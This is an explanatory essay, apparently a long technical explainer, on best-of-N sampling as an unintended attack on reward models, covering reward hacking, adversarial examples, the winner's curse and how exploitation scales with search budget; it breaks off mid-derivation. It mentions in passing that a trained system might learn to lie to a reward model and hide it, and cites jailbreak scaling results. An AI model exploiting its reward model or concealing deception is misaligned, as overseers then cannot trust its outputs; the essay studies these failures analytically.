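# Best-of-N Sampling as an Unintended Black-Box Attack on Reward Models

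## Reward models, best-of-N sampling and black-box attacks

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. The system draws N answers to the same prompt, a scoring model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. The scoring model is usually a reward model, a trained model whose numerical score stands in for human judgement or for correctness. Its scores contain errors, so a search for the highest score can find overrated answers as well as good ones. Researchers have studied a similar kind of search for more than a decade in work on adversarial attacks, in which someone looks for inputs that a trained model gets wrong. Much of this work concerns how many tries the attacker needs and which defences raise that number.

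### Training a reward model from pairs of answers

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal answer themselves, and reward models take advantage of this. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and a long list of these pairs forms the training set. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert gives a pair of one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. The preferred answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths more than the longer ones. The rejected answer mentions only that light interacts with the atmosphere.

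Developers usually build the scorer from an existing language model by replacing the layer that outputs the next word with one that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which documents the training of a family of Nvidia reasoning models, describes a large reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters. Training went through the human preference pairs only once, because longer training gave no improvement.

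The link between pairs and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1.5 points gives 82%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log P over all the pairs. A pair in which the preferred answer leads by 1.5 points adds 0.20 to this loss. A pair in which it trails by 1.5 points adds 1.70, so pairs in the wrong order affect the parameters most.

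The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute utility. Best-of-N mostly avoids this problem because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

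Other scorers can be used in the same way. Where answers are either right or wrong, as in much of mathematics, developers can train an outcome reward model on individual answers labeled correct or incorrect, or a process reward model on labels for each reasoning step. They can also use a checker that returns only pass or fail, such as a set of unit tests for a program.

### Why the score is only a proxy

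The proxy score is the number that the reward model or checker outputs. The true reward is the quality this score should measure. Nobody can observe it directly in ordinary use, so experimenters approximate it with a stronger judge, hidden tests or known correct answers.

Some of the gap between the two comes from the labels. Annotators work under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions. They may prefer a longer answer because it appears more helpful, or reward a confident wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A model that fits their choices well will also reproduce these habits.

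Fitting the reward model adds further errors. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a Bradley–Terry reward model does no reasoning and so tends to rely on surface features that correlate with the label. In mathematics, it has difficulty learning whether an answer is correct and relies instead on how detailed the solution is. Detail and correctness presumably go together in most training pairs, and the shortcut causes few errors as long as they do.

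The training pairs also cover only a small part of what a language model can write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, express the true utility of an answer as the learned score plus an error term. The error may be small on average over the comparisons in the data but very large for a few answers. When someone picks the answer with the highest score, the error on that answer matters, and a small average error is little evidence that it is small.

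Checkers are also proxies. A program can pass its unit tests and still fail on inputs nobody thought to test. Liu and colleagues remark that even a sound check usually captures a narrow notion of quality that leaves out things like safety and tone.

### Best-of-N, with eight candidates

Given a prompt, a base model that writes answers and a reward model that scores them, best-of-N runs as follows:

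1. Draw N answers independently from the base model.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy score.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the base model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats it as closely related to rejection sampling, in which developers generate and score answers in the same way but then train the model on the winning ones. Lambert adds that related techniques often run behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each question. A query is one scoring of one candidate, and the search budget is the number of queries used on a prompt, which in best-of-N is N.

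Suppose a base model is asked why the sky is blue and gives the eight answers below, in this order. The numbers are illustrative, and both scores run from 0 to 10 so that one can subtract the true reward from the proxy score.

| Draw | Answer | Proxy score | True reward | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mentions the atmosphere, gives no mechanism | 3.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Right mechanism in muddled words | 4.8 | 5 | −0.2 |
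| 3 | Claims that the sky reflects the sea | 2.9 | 1 | +1.9 |
| 4 | Clear and correct account of scattering | 7.4 | 9 | −1.6 |
| 5 | Correct, but omits which colours scatter most | 6.0 | 6 | 0.0 |
| 6 | Off the subject | 1.2 | 0 | +1.2 |
| 7 | Long, confident and technical, with a false mechanism | 8.6 | 2 | +6.6 |
| 8 | Correct, a little clumsy | 6.7 | 8 | −1.3 |

With N = 1, the user gets draw 1, whose true reward is 3. With N = 4, draw 4 has the highest proxy score, and the true reward rises to 9. With N = 8, the user gets draw 7, which has the highest proxy score in the table but a true reward of only 2, worse than with no search. When a larger search budget lowers the true reward while the proxy score keeps rising, the fall is called inference-time reward hacking.

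The reward model in this example is reasonably accurate. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and it puts 23 of them (82%) in the right order. All five mistakes involve draw 7, which a search through the whole table is certain to find.

The order of the draws exaggerates the effect somewhat, because draw 7 could just as well have come first. Averaged over every order of the eight answers, the true reward still rises and then falls, from 4.25 at N = 1 to about 5.1 at N = 4 and 2 at N = 8. How soon a real search finds an answer like draw 7 depends on the error tail, which is the distribution of the reward model's largest overestimates. In a heavy tail, extreme overestimates are comparatively common.

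### Measuring how far selection moves the output

Selection changes which answers users receive, even though the base model stays the same. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model produces the answer y, and q(y) the probability that y comes out of the selection. The usual measure of how far q has moved from p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) ), summed over all answers y

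The KL divergence from the base model measures how much selection changes the distribution of answers. For each answer, we take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection makes it, then average over the answers that selection returns. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection concentrates on answers that the base model rarely gives.

For best-of-N, q follows from a short argument. The winning score is at most t only if all N scores are at most t. If a single draw stays at or below t with probability F, the winner therefore does so with probability F to the power N. From this researchers derived a formula that many papers quote for the divergence:

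log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.64 for N = 4, 1.20 for N = 8 and 5.9 for N = 1000. When N is large, doubling it adds only about 0.69.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence and in general not its exact value. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-N returns the worse answer only if all N draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^N. As N grows, the output approaches always being the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when each possible answer is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the N draws. Long free-form answers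 meet this condition more easily than yes-or-no answers.

In the table, the improvement up to N = 4 and the collapse at N = 8 both count as movement away from the base model, because the definition does not depend on quality.

### Adversarial examples and black-box attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a trained model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case, a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers added a faint pattern, only as strong as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but the classifier labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that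 reprints the pictures.

The pattern came from a calculation. The gradient of the classifier's error tells an attacker, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

change = ε · sign(gradient)

One such shift hardly matters, but an image contains many thousands of pixel values, and the small effects add up. Random noise of the same strength changes the output far less because its effects cancel out on average.

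Computing that gradient requires access to the model's weights, so this is a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines an attack as white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box if the attacker has little or none. A black-box attacker typically has query access, meaning they can submit inputs and read the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

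Query-based black-box attacks are classified by what the attacker receives in response to each query. In a score-based attack, the attacker receives numbers, such as the probability of each label. In a decision-based attack, the attacker receives only the final decision, such as a label or a pass or fail. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that decision-based attacks should be a separate category because deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, even if it looks nothing like the target image. It then takes random steps towards the target and keeps only those after which the classifier is still wrong.

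Scores give the attacker more information. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways of using them. An attacker can estimate the gradient by querying points close to the current image and recording how the score changes. Or the attacker can try a small random change, keep it only if the score moves in the desired direction, and repeat until the query budget runs out.

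Both methods are adaptive search, in which earlier scores shape later candidates. The Boundary Attack is also adaptive, but it uses decisions instead of scores. Adaptive search is possible with language models too. Beam search extends the partial answers that score best so far, and evolutionary search varies the best complete ones. Best-of-N is blind sampling, in which earlier scores don't affect later candidates, so the eighth draw in the table would have been just as likely whatever scores the first seven had received.

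A system that searches with a reward model has the same access as a score-based attacker, and one that searches with a checker has the same access as a decision-based attacker, though nobody who runs either intends an attack. The standard measure of an attack is its success rate, which for classifiers is the share of attempts that end in a wrong label within the budget. This needs only a small change for reward models, where it becomes the share of attempts in which a bad answer scores above a good one, as when draw 7 beats draw 4.

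## The argument that choosing the best of many samples is an attack

Best-of-N and a score-based attack run almost the same program. If the resemblance goes deep enough, then what researchers know about attacks, above all how success grows with the number of queries, should also hold for reward models. The correspondence looks like this:

| | Attack on an image classifier | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
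| Attacker | A person or program looking for an error | The sampler, which draws the answers and keeps one |
| Target | The classifier | The reward model |
| Query | One image submitted | One candidate scored |
| Query budget | The number of images the attacker may submit | N |
| Permitted inputs | Images that differ only slightly from an original | Answers that the base model can produce |
| Success | A wrong label | A bad answer that outranks every good one |

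The last row matches the description of the method in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026). On a problem with a definite solution, best-of-N returns a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct candidate beats the highest-scoring wrong one. A bad answer can also win because none of the candidates was better. If the base model is right 10% of the time, all four candidates are wrong in about 66% of best-of-4 searches. No reward model could have picked a correct answer in those searches, so a fair count of successful attacks leaves them out. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on a question-answering model called Jev, also excludes failures that occur without an attack. It sends every unaltered question to Jev twice, and a question that Jev gets wrong either time doesn't count towards the attack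 success rate.

The search in that benchmark also illustrates how close the two procedures are. In each round, a language model proposes 24 edits to a question, and the search sends each edited question to Jev once and keeps the most damaging edit so far. One round is best-of-N with N = 24, except for the generator's input. The attacking generator receives the reference answer and a record of earlier edits with their results, while the base model in best-of-N receives only the user's prompt.

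### Optimising a main system against a helper

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, gave the general form of this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for making AI systems safe use helper models, such as reward models, to train or check a main system. Gleave argues that every trained model that does a non-trivial task probably has errors that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit. If developers optimise the main system for the helper's output, the training objective rewards exploiting those errors.

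Gleave rates the danger by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model scores medium for ability and high for incentive, which makes the overall risk high. A helper that only inspects the finished system is safer, because its results are not used in training. Some selection pressure remains, however, because a developer whose expensive system fails the check will probably adjust the training and try again. Each retry is another chance to produce a system whose faults the check misses, so the process amounts to best-of-N sampling with whole training runs as the candidates.

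The adversary in this argument can be simple. Gleave writes that in practice it might be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as stochastic gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a network's weights in small steps. Many algorithms for making adversarial examples are far simpler than the networks they fool. Gleave cites an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, as evidence that skill does not protect a model. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation that went into KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program.

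That opponent learned from repeated games against its target, so it had much more feedback than a best-of-N sampler gets. Gleave mentions best-of-N as one of the gentler ways to optimise. According to earlier results that the post cites, it performs about as well as reinforcement learning and stays closer to the base model, though large N takes too much computation. The post therefore supports the claim that optimisation without intent can act as an adversary, but it doesn't show whether best-of-N optimises hard enough to be dangerous.

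### Turner's argument about graders

In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a related argument about AI systems that choose among plans. In his example, an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" predicts how many diamonds each would produce. If the actor's only aim is a high grade, a plan that fools the grader is at least as good as one that makes diamonds. It may well be better, since physical limits restrict how many diamonds a plan can make but may not restrict how high a mistaken grade can go.

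Turner illustrates this with two schoolchildren. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about what his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. As the second child gets to know his mother better, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that involves being near the teacher, so he does a bit less schoolwork and spends more time at the gym.

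Someone who rates n options and takes the highest-rated one selects more strongly for overestimates as n grows, and a search over all possible plans includes the ones that the grader misjudges worst. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence. The argument doesn't apply to everyday decisions, though. A researcher who thinks of three projects for next month and picks the most promising may choose badly, but the options are few and nobody designed them to mislead.

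Best-of-N lies somewhere between these cases. The base model generates ordinary candidates without using the score, much as the researcher does. But the selection step uses only the score, and N can be in the thousands.

Several readers replied that the problem is not limited to graders. They argued that any method of building a useful AI system selects strongly for what some source of information says is good, so if that information is slightly wrong, the results will be bad whether the mistake is in a grader or in values instilled by training. Another reader objected that planners which generate options and pick the best are useful and have no ready substitute, so somebody will have to make them safe. Another reply was that a grader with errors can still be good enough if the particular actor it grades cannot find them. On that view, a reward model is robust only relative to a given amount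 of search, and one that is safe at N = 16 might fail at N = 16,000.

Readers also distinguished sampling from maximising. One of them imagined asking GPT-3, an early large language model, for a long essay in praise of a company. Sampling would mostly give a reasonable essay, the reader expected, while a search for the text with the best possible score would tend to end in something like "good good good" repeated for 600 tokens. Another reader put the distinction into a formula. Suppose we choose the distribution of answers q that maximises the average score minus the KL divergence from the base model p. The solution is

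q(y) ∝ p(y) · e^score(y)

The score multiplies the base model's probability, so an answer that the base model hardly ever writes stays rare unless its score is enormous. Turner's worst case assumes a search without this constraint. The base model also constrains best-of-N, although not in the way the formula describes.

### Where the comparison is weakest

Best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is under the base model. The sampler can only return an answer it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given answer at least once in N tries is at most N times its probability on a single try. This limit matters because some of the worst errors of reward models occur on text that looks nothing like normal writing. Gleave notes that reward models give erroneously high scores to gibberish, which is why developers penalise divergence from the base model during reinforcement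 learning. If a base model writes a certain string of gibberish once in a billion answers, best-of-1000 returns it at most once in a million.

The same limit protects much less against common kinds of error. Suppose that 1% of a base model's answers are long, confident and false, and that the reward model overrates them all. A search with N = 8 draws at least one such answer 8% of the time, and with N = 100, 63% of the time. Best-of-N will mostly find fluent mistakes like draw 7 in the sky example, which are harder for a user to notice than gibberish. An attack also doesn't have to construct its inputs. Gleave's list of realistic attacks on image classifiers includes picking misleading images from an existing dataset.

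Best-of-N also doesn't use the scores of earlier samples to choose later ones. Adaptive attacks can succeed with far fewer queries, so best-of-N is a slow attack at best. This raises the number of samples needed before problems appear, but if the reward model's errors are common enough, best-of-N will still find them.

When an attack alters a photograph of a panda, the photograph still shows a panda, so a change in the classifier's label proves that the classifier is wrong. Best-of-N has no original input to compare against, so a high score may reflect a large error or an excellent answer, and somebody has to judge the winner separately to find out which. An attacker who doesn't have to preserve an original input also has more inputs to choose from. Gleave reports that no effective defence against such unrestricted attacks exists outside toy settings.

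Intent matters mainly because it determines what the search looks for. An attacker takes an answer of low true quality and tries to make the reward model's error large. Best-of-N, as *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) describes it, maximises the sum of quality and error, so a point of real quality helps a candidate as much as a point of error. When the candidates differ widely in quality and the errors are small, the winner usually wins because of its quality. Three of the four highest-scoring answers about the sky, for example, are good. This is a serious problem for the attack view at small budgets, where the search mostly finds what the user wanted.

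### Whether human feedback is enough

Another objection accepts that optimisation exploits reward models but disputes that this matters much. In the comments under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a critic argued that training with human feedback corrects itself. The main system learns to exploit an error, the resulting answers appear among those people review, the reviewers mark them down, and the next reward model no longer makes that error. On this view, the reward model only has to be accurate on the answers the current system gives. Poor robustness then means that developers need more human feedback, and the critic's impression was that larger models need less.

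Gleave agreed up to a point but thought the difference in the amount of feedback needed could be profound. It might grow linearly with the difficulty of the task if each correction teaches the reward model something general, but exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one. Researchers had trained models directly on adversarial examples, and those models remained vulnerable, so Gleave saw no reason to expect better from ordinary feedback.

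The critic then said the problem would be serious only if the need for feedback started to rise with scale, the present trend was too slow, or exploitation did harm that the amount of feedback does not measure. For example, a system might learn to lie by practising on the reward model. Gleave worried most about this last possibility, because further training might teach such a system to hide its lying better instead of stopping it. Gleave later mostly accepted that the problem comes down to the amount of feedback when people can judge the answers themselves, but not when the answers are too complex for them to judge.

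The reward model gets no human feedback during a best-of-N search, so its errors stay fixed however large N becomes. Between searches, though, developers can have people review the winning answers and retrain the reward model on them. The critic's case is stronger here than in reinforcement learning because the base model stays the same and does not move on to new exploits. Gleave's main worry is also weaker here, because the base model learns nothing from a bad answer that wins unless developers later train it on the winners.

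### The winner's curse as a rival description

Statisticians have a much older explanation for disappointing winners, called the winner's curse. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated it most. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the same idea through management research, under the names "post-decision surprise" and "optimizer's curse". This explanation doesn't involve an attack, because choosing the largest of several noisy estimates is enough to make the chosen one too high on average.

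Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the size of the effect. Let the true qualities of the candidates follow a normal distribution with variance s², and let each score contain an independent normal error with variance e². Write κ for the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. On average, the winner leads the mean candidate by

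lead in score = κ · √(s² + e²)

lead in true quality = κ · s² / √(s² + e²)

With s = e = 1, the winner of four candidates is on average 1.46 points above the mean in score and 0.73 above it in quality. With 16 candidates, the figures are 2.50 and 1.25. Under these assumptions, increasing N always raises both the expected overestimate and the expected true quality of the winner.

Hu and Tang tested their model on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the winner's real lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the average, more strongly when the scores are less reliable. It reduced the error in the winners' mean estimated lead from 5.0 percentage points to at most 0.6. Shrinkage helps best-of-N less than this suggests,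 because if all candidates' scores shrink by the same proportion, their order does not change and the user receives the same answer.

Independent errors of equal size cannot explain the collapse at N = 8 in the sky example. Other statistical models can, still without an attacker. Yano and colleagues show that accuracy rises and then falls if correct answers have the higher average score but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With normal distributions, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

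N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means differ by 1, this happens at about N = 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and at about N = 3,000 when they differ by 0.25.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example with no random noise. A fitted model of the wrong shape predicts the best outcome at the highest level of a treatment, but the true outcome peaks at an intermediate level and drops to zero at the highest. If the peak lies halfway, the model predicts 75% of the best achievable outcome at the highest level, where the real outcome is zero. The model can still pass ordinary checks of accuracy and calibration, because the optimiser picks a point unlike most of the data.

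A fall in true reward at large N is therefore poor evidence for the attack view specifically. For plain best-of-N, the joint distribution of scores and true rewards among the base model's answers is enough to calculate the expected true reward at every N, without treating the search as an attack. The attack view adds claims about where the reward model's errors lie and how a different search could exploit them.

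If the argument is right, overrated answers have features in common, such as a confident technical style, which a search can discover and reuse. An adaptive search should therefore find overrated answers with fewer queries than blind sampling. If the errors were independent from one answer to the next, a high score for one answer would not help the search find errors in similar answers.

Reward models should also share some of their errors. Gleave points out that adversarial examples often transfer between models, though sometimes weakly. For example, the opponent trained against KataGo won about 3% of its games against another Go program, Leela Zero, without further training. Averaging several reward models would then remove less error than if their mistakes were independent.

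If choosing the best of many samples is an attack, tests on ordinary samples will make a reward model look safer than it is under a stronger search. Suppose developers fit a correction or a limit on N using independent draws from the base model. It could fail at the same number of queries when a search uses earlier scores to generate new candidates.

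## What probability theory says about larger search budgets

Suppose that one in 10,000 of a base model's answers to a prompt is bad but scores higher than every good answer. Best-of-N returns such an answer whenever it draws one. If e is the share of these answers, one draw misses them with probability 1 − e, and N independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − e)^N. The search therefore returns a bad answer with probability

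1 − (1 − e)^N

For e = 1/10,000, the risk is about 1% at N = 100, 9.5% at N = 1,000 and 63% at N = 10,000. While N is much smaller than 1/e, the risk is close to N · e, so drawing ten times as many samples multiplies the risk by almost ten. The growth slows only once bad winners are common.

The formula is this simple because it assumes the bad answers score higher than every good one. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by less, a good answer can still outscore it, and a larger budget makes it more likely that the samples include both. The formula also treats e as a property of one prompt, while a deployed system answers many prompts.

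### Prompts that differ in their exposure

A reward model may have a common blind spot on one prompt and almost none on another. To describe this, let e vary across prompts according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is

C · e^(a−1) · (1 − e)^(b−1)

where the constant C makes the total probability 1. When a is below 1, many prompts have an e very close to zero.

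If the system runs best-of-N on every prompt, the share of prompts that still have no bad winner is the average of (1 − e)^N over this density. For large N, only prompts with a tiny e are left, so the factor (1 − e)^(b−1) is close to 1 and we can drop it. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) solves the same integral for a different purpose, the share of problems that a model has not solved after many attempts. The trick is to substitute z = N · e. Then (1 − z/N)^N approaches exp(−z), and the powers of N move to the front:

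share not yet exploited ≈ C · N^(−a) · ∫ z^(a−1) · exp(−z) dz

The remaining integral doesn't depend on N, so the share falls as N^(−a). With a = 0.5, quadrupling the budget halves the share, and multiplying the budget by 100 cuts the share to a tenth.

The table compares this with the case where every prompt has the same e. The average e is 1/10,000 in both columns, and the Beta distribution has a = 0.5 and b = 4,999.5.

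| N | Prompts exploited, same e everywhere | Prompts exploited, e varies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 42% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| 400,000 | practically 100% | 89% |

At small budgets only the average e matters, and the columns hardly differ. The power law appears once N is well above b. For example, between N = 100,000 and N = 400,000, the share of prompts not yet exploited falls from 22% to 11%. For a given average e, variation between prompts lowers the number of prompts exploited, because the overrated answers are concentrated on a few prompts. Variation also means that if the exploitation rate levels off, the developer may only have run out of prompts that are easy to exploit.

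Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in jailbreaking, where an attacker repeats a harmful request in many variants until a model complies. They used 159 harmful prompts and measured failure by the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the failure rate when failures are rare. For each prompt, this measure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but for most models its average over prompts followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every prompt within the budget, so there were no highly resistant prompts to slow the fall in the average.

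The Beta distribution is convenient, but the power law doesn't require it. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent a appears whenever the density of e behaves like e^(a−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, doesn't appear otherwise. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already fitted Beta distributions to language models' failures on difficult tasks. These results concern solved problems and successful jailbreaks, so a = 0.5 is only an illustration for reward models. Measuring a is hard because 10,000 samples aren't enough to distinguish an e of 1/100,000 from zero, and prompts with an e that small determine the curve's shape at large N.

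### The part of the score range that a budget tests

A fuller model drops the assumption that bad answers outscore all good ones. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) replaces each score with its quantile u, the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. If no two answers tie, the quantile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

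The winner's quantile is at most u with probability u^N, and differentiating gives its density, N · u^(N−1). Now let Q(u) be the average true reward of the answers at quantile u. The expected true reward of best-of-N is the average of Q, weighted by that density:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, from 0 to 1

Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the identity is older, but they draw several consequences from it. The reward model affects the result only through how it ranks the answers, so rescaling its scores without changing their order has no effect. The budget affects only the weights, which shift towards u = 1 as N grows. The winner comes from the top 1/N of scores with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 63%, and from the top 3/N with probability about 95%. The answers that matter most are therefore the top 1.6% when N = 64 and the top 0.1% when N = 1,000.

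To see what this can do, imagine a reward model that ranks answers perfectly except at the very top. Let the true reward equal u for the lowest 99% of scores and 0 for the highest 1%. This reward model puts 98% of all pairs in the right order, which would be an excellent result in an ordinary test. The integral gives

V(N) = N/(N + 1) · 0.99^(N+1)

| N | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
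| 4 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | under 0.001 |

The peak comes at about N = 10, even though the search then draws one of the worthless answers less than 10% of the time. At that point, an extra draw raises the reward by only about 1/N², or 0.01, if no worthless answer is drawn, and it adds a risk of about 0.01 of losing nearly all of the reward. By N = 69, the search does worse than returning a random answer. So the best budget can be much smaller than the budget at which failures become common.

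Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more draw. The new answer changes the outcome only if it outscores the current winner, and the true reward then changes by the difference in Q between the two quantiles. They use this to prove that V(N) cannot change direction more often than Q does. If Q never falls, a larger budget never lowers V(N), and if Q rises and then falls, V(N) has a single peak. The result also holds for averages over prompts, but an average can have more turns than the curve for any single prompt. For example, easy prompts might peak at small budgets and hard ones much later.

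The same quantiles also give the formula for the KL divergence from the base model. A single draw has density 1 at every quantile, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by N · u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

log N + (N − 1) · average of log u = log N − (N − 1)/N

because log u averages −1/N for the winners. The result is 3.17 for N = 64 and 5.91 for N = 1,000.

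The formula is exact when scores are continuous and no answer has a positive probability of appearing twice. For language models it is only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues showed that it exceeds the true divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. If δ is one in a billion, the difference is at most 0.002 at N = 1,000. If δ is one in a million, the difference is at most 0.008 at N = 64, but at N = 1,000 the limit rises to 2.0, which is nearly useless.

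Ties also lower the divergence. If a checker passes 10% of the answers and the system picks at random among those, the divergence never exceeds log 10, or about 2.30, however many answers the system draws.

Neither version measures how much of the reward model's error the search has reached. Raising N from 64 to 1,000 less than doubles the divergence but makes the range of scores that decides the outcome about 16 times narrower.

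### How the error tail decides the outcome

Whether Q falls near the top depends on the reward model's largest errors. Gui and colleagues first study the case in which the true reward has an upper limit and the proxy score is the true reward plus an independent error.

Take answers that are either correct (true reward 1) or wrong (true reward 0). An answer can reach a high score s by being correct with an error of s − 1, or by being wrong with an error of s. If p is the density of the errors, the odds that it is correct are

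(odds for a random answer) · p(s − 1) / p(s)

The ratio measures how much rarer an error becomes when it is one point larger. With Gaussian errors, the ratio grows without limit as s increases, so a very high score is strong evidence of a correct answer. With Laplace errors, whose density falls exponentially, each extra point makes an error rarer by the same factor, so beyond a certain score the odds that the answer is correct stop changing. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is hardly rarer than one of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence about whether the answer is correct.

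The table shows the probability that an answer with a given score is correct, assuming that 10% of the base model's answers are correct. The errors in the first three columns of percentages have a scale of 1, and the heavy-tailed errors follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. In the last column, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong answers.

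| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student t | Gaussian, wider for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 79% | 23% | 22% | 6% |
| 6 | 96% | 23% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 23% | 14% | practically 0% |

A larger budget moves the winner down the table. Gui and colleagues prove what happens as the budget grows without bound, for any true reward with an upper limit. Under Gaussian errors, best-of-N keeps improving towards the best possible reward. Under Laplace errors, it levels off somewhere between the base model's average and the best possible reward. Under heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the base model's average, so if any budget improves on that average, some finite budget is best.

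Approaching these limits can take many samples. The largest of 1,000 standard normal errors is 3.2 on average, and the largest of a million is 4.9, so in the Gaussian case the last improvements require enormous numbers of samples. In the Laplace case, the search approaches its plateau quickly, and further samples add almost nothing.

For Student t errors with ν degrees of freedom, the advantage over a random answer eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν). With ν = 3, multiplying the budget by eight then halves the advantage. With ν = 30, halving it takes about a billion times the budget, so a developer would probably never notice that the tail is heavy.

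The peak can still occur at a small budget. When half of the base model's answers are correct, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best budget is 5 samples for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes these budgets, but it lowers the peaks.

For independent errors, the exact condition for safety is that the logarithm of the error density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors. A larger budget then never lowers the expected true reward. For every other error density, some reward with two possible values makes Q fall somewhere.

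If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, a large enough search eventually gains nothing, but its result is no worse than with no search. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is weak when too much optimisation is merely useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful.

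### Errors that are largest on bad answers

The last column of the table has the worst results, even though it has no heavy tail. Wrong answers score lower on average than correct ones, and a score of 2 still doubles the chance that an answer is correct, but at a score of 6 almost every answer is wrong.

The logarithm of the normal density explains the reversal. For an answer with true reward r whose errors have standard deviation σ, the density at score s contains these terms:

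−s²/(2σ²) + s · r/σ² − r²/(2σ²)

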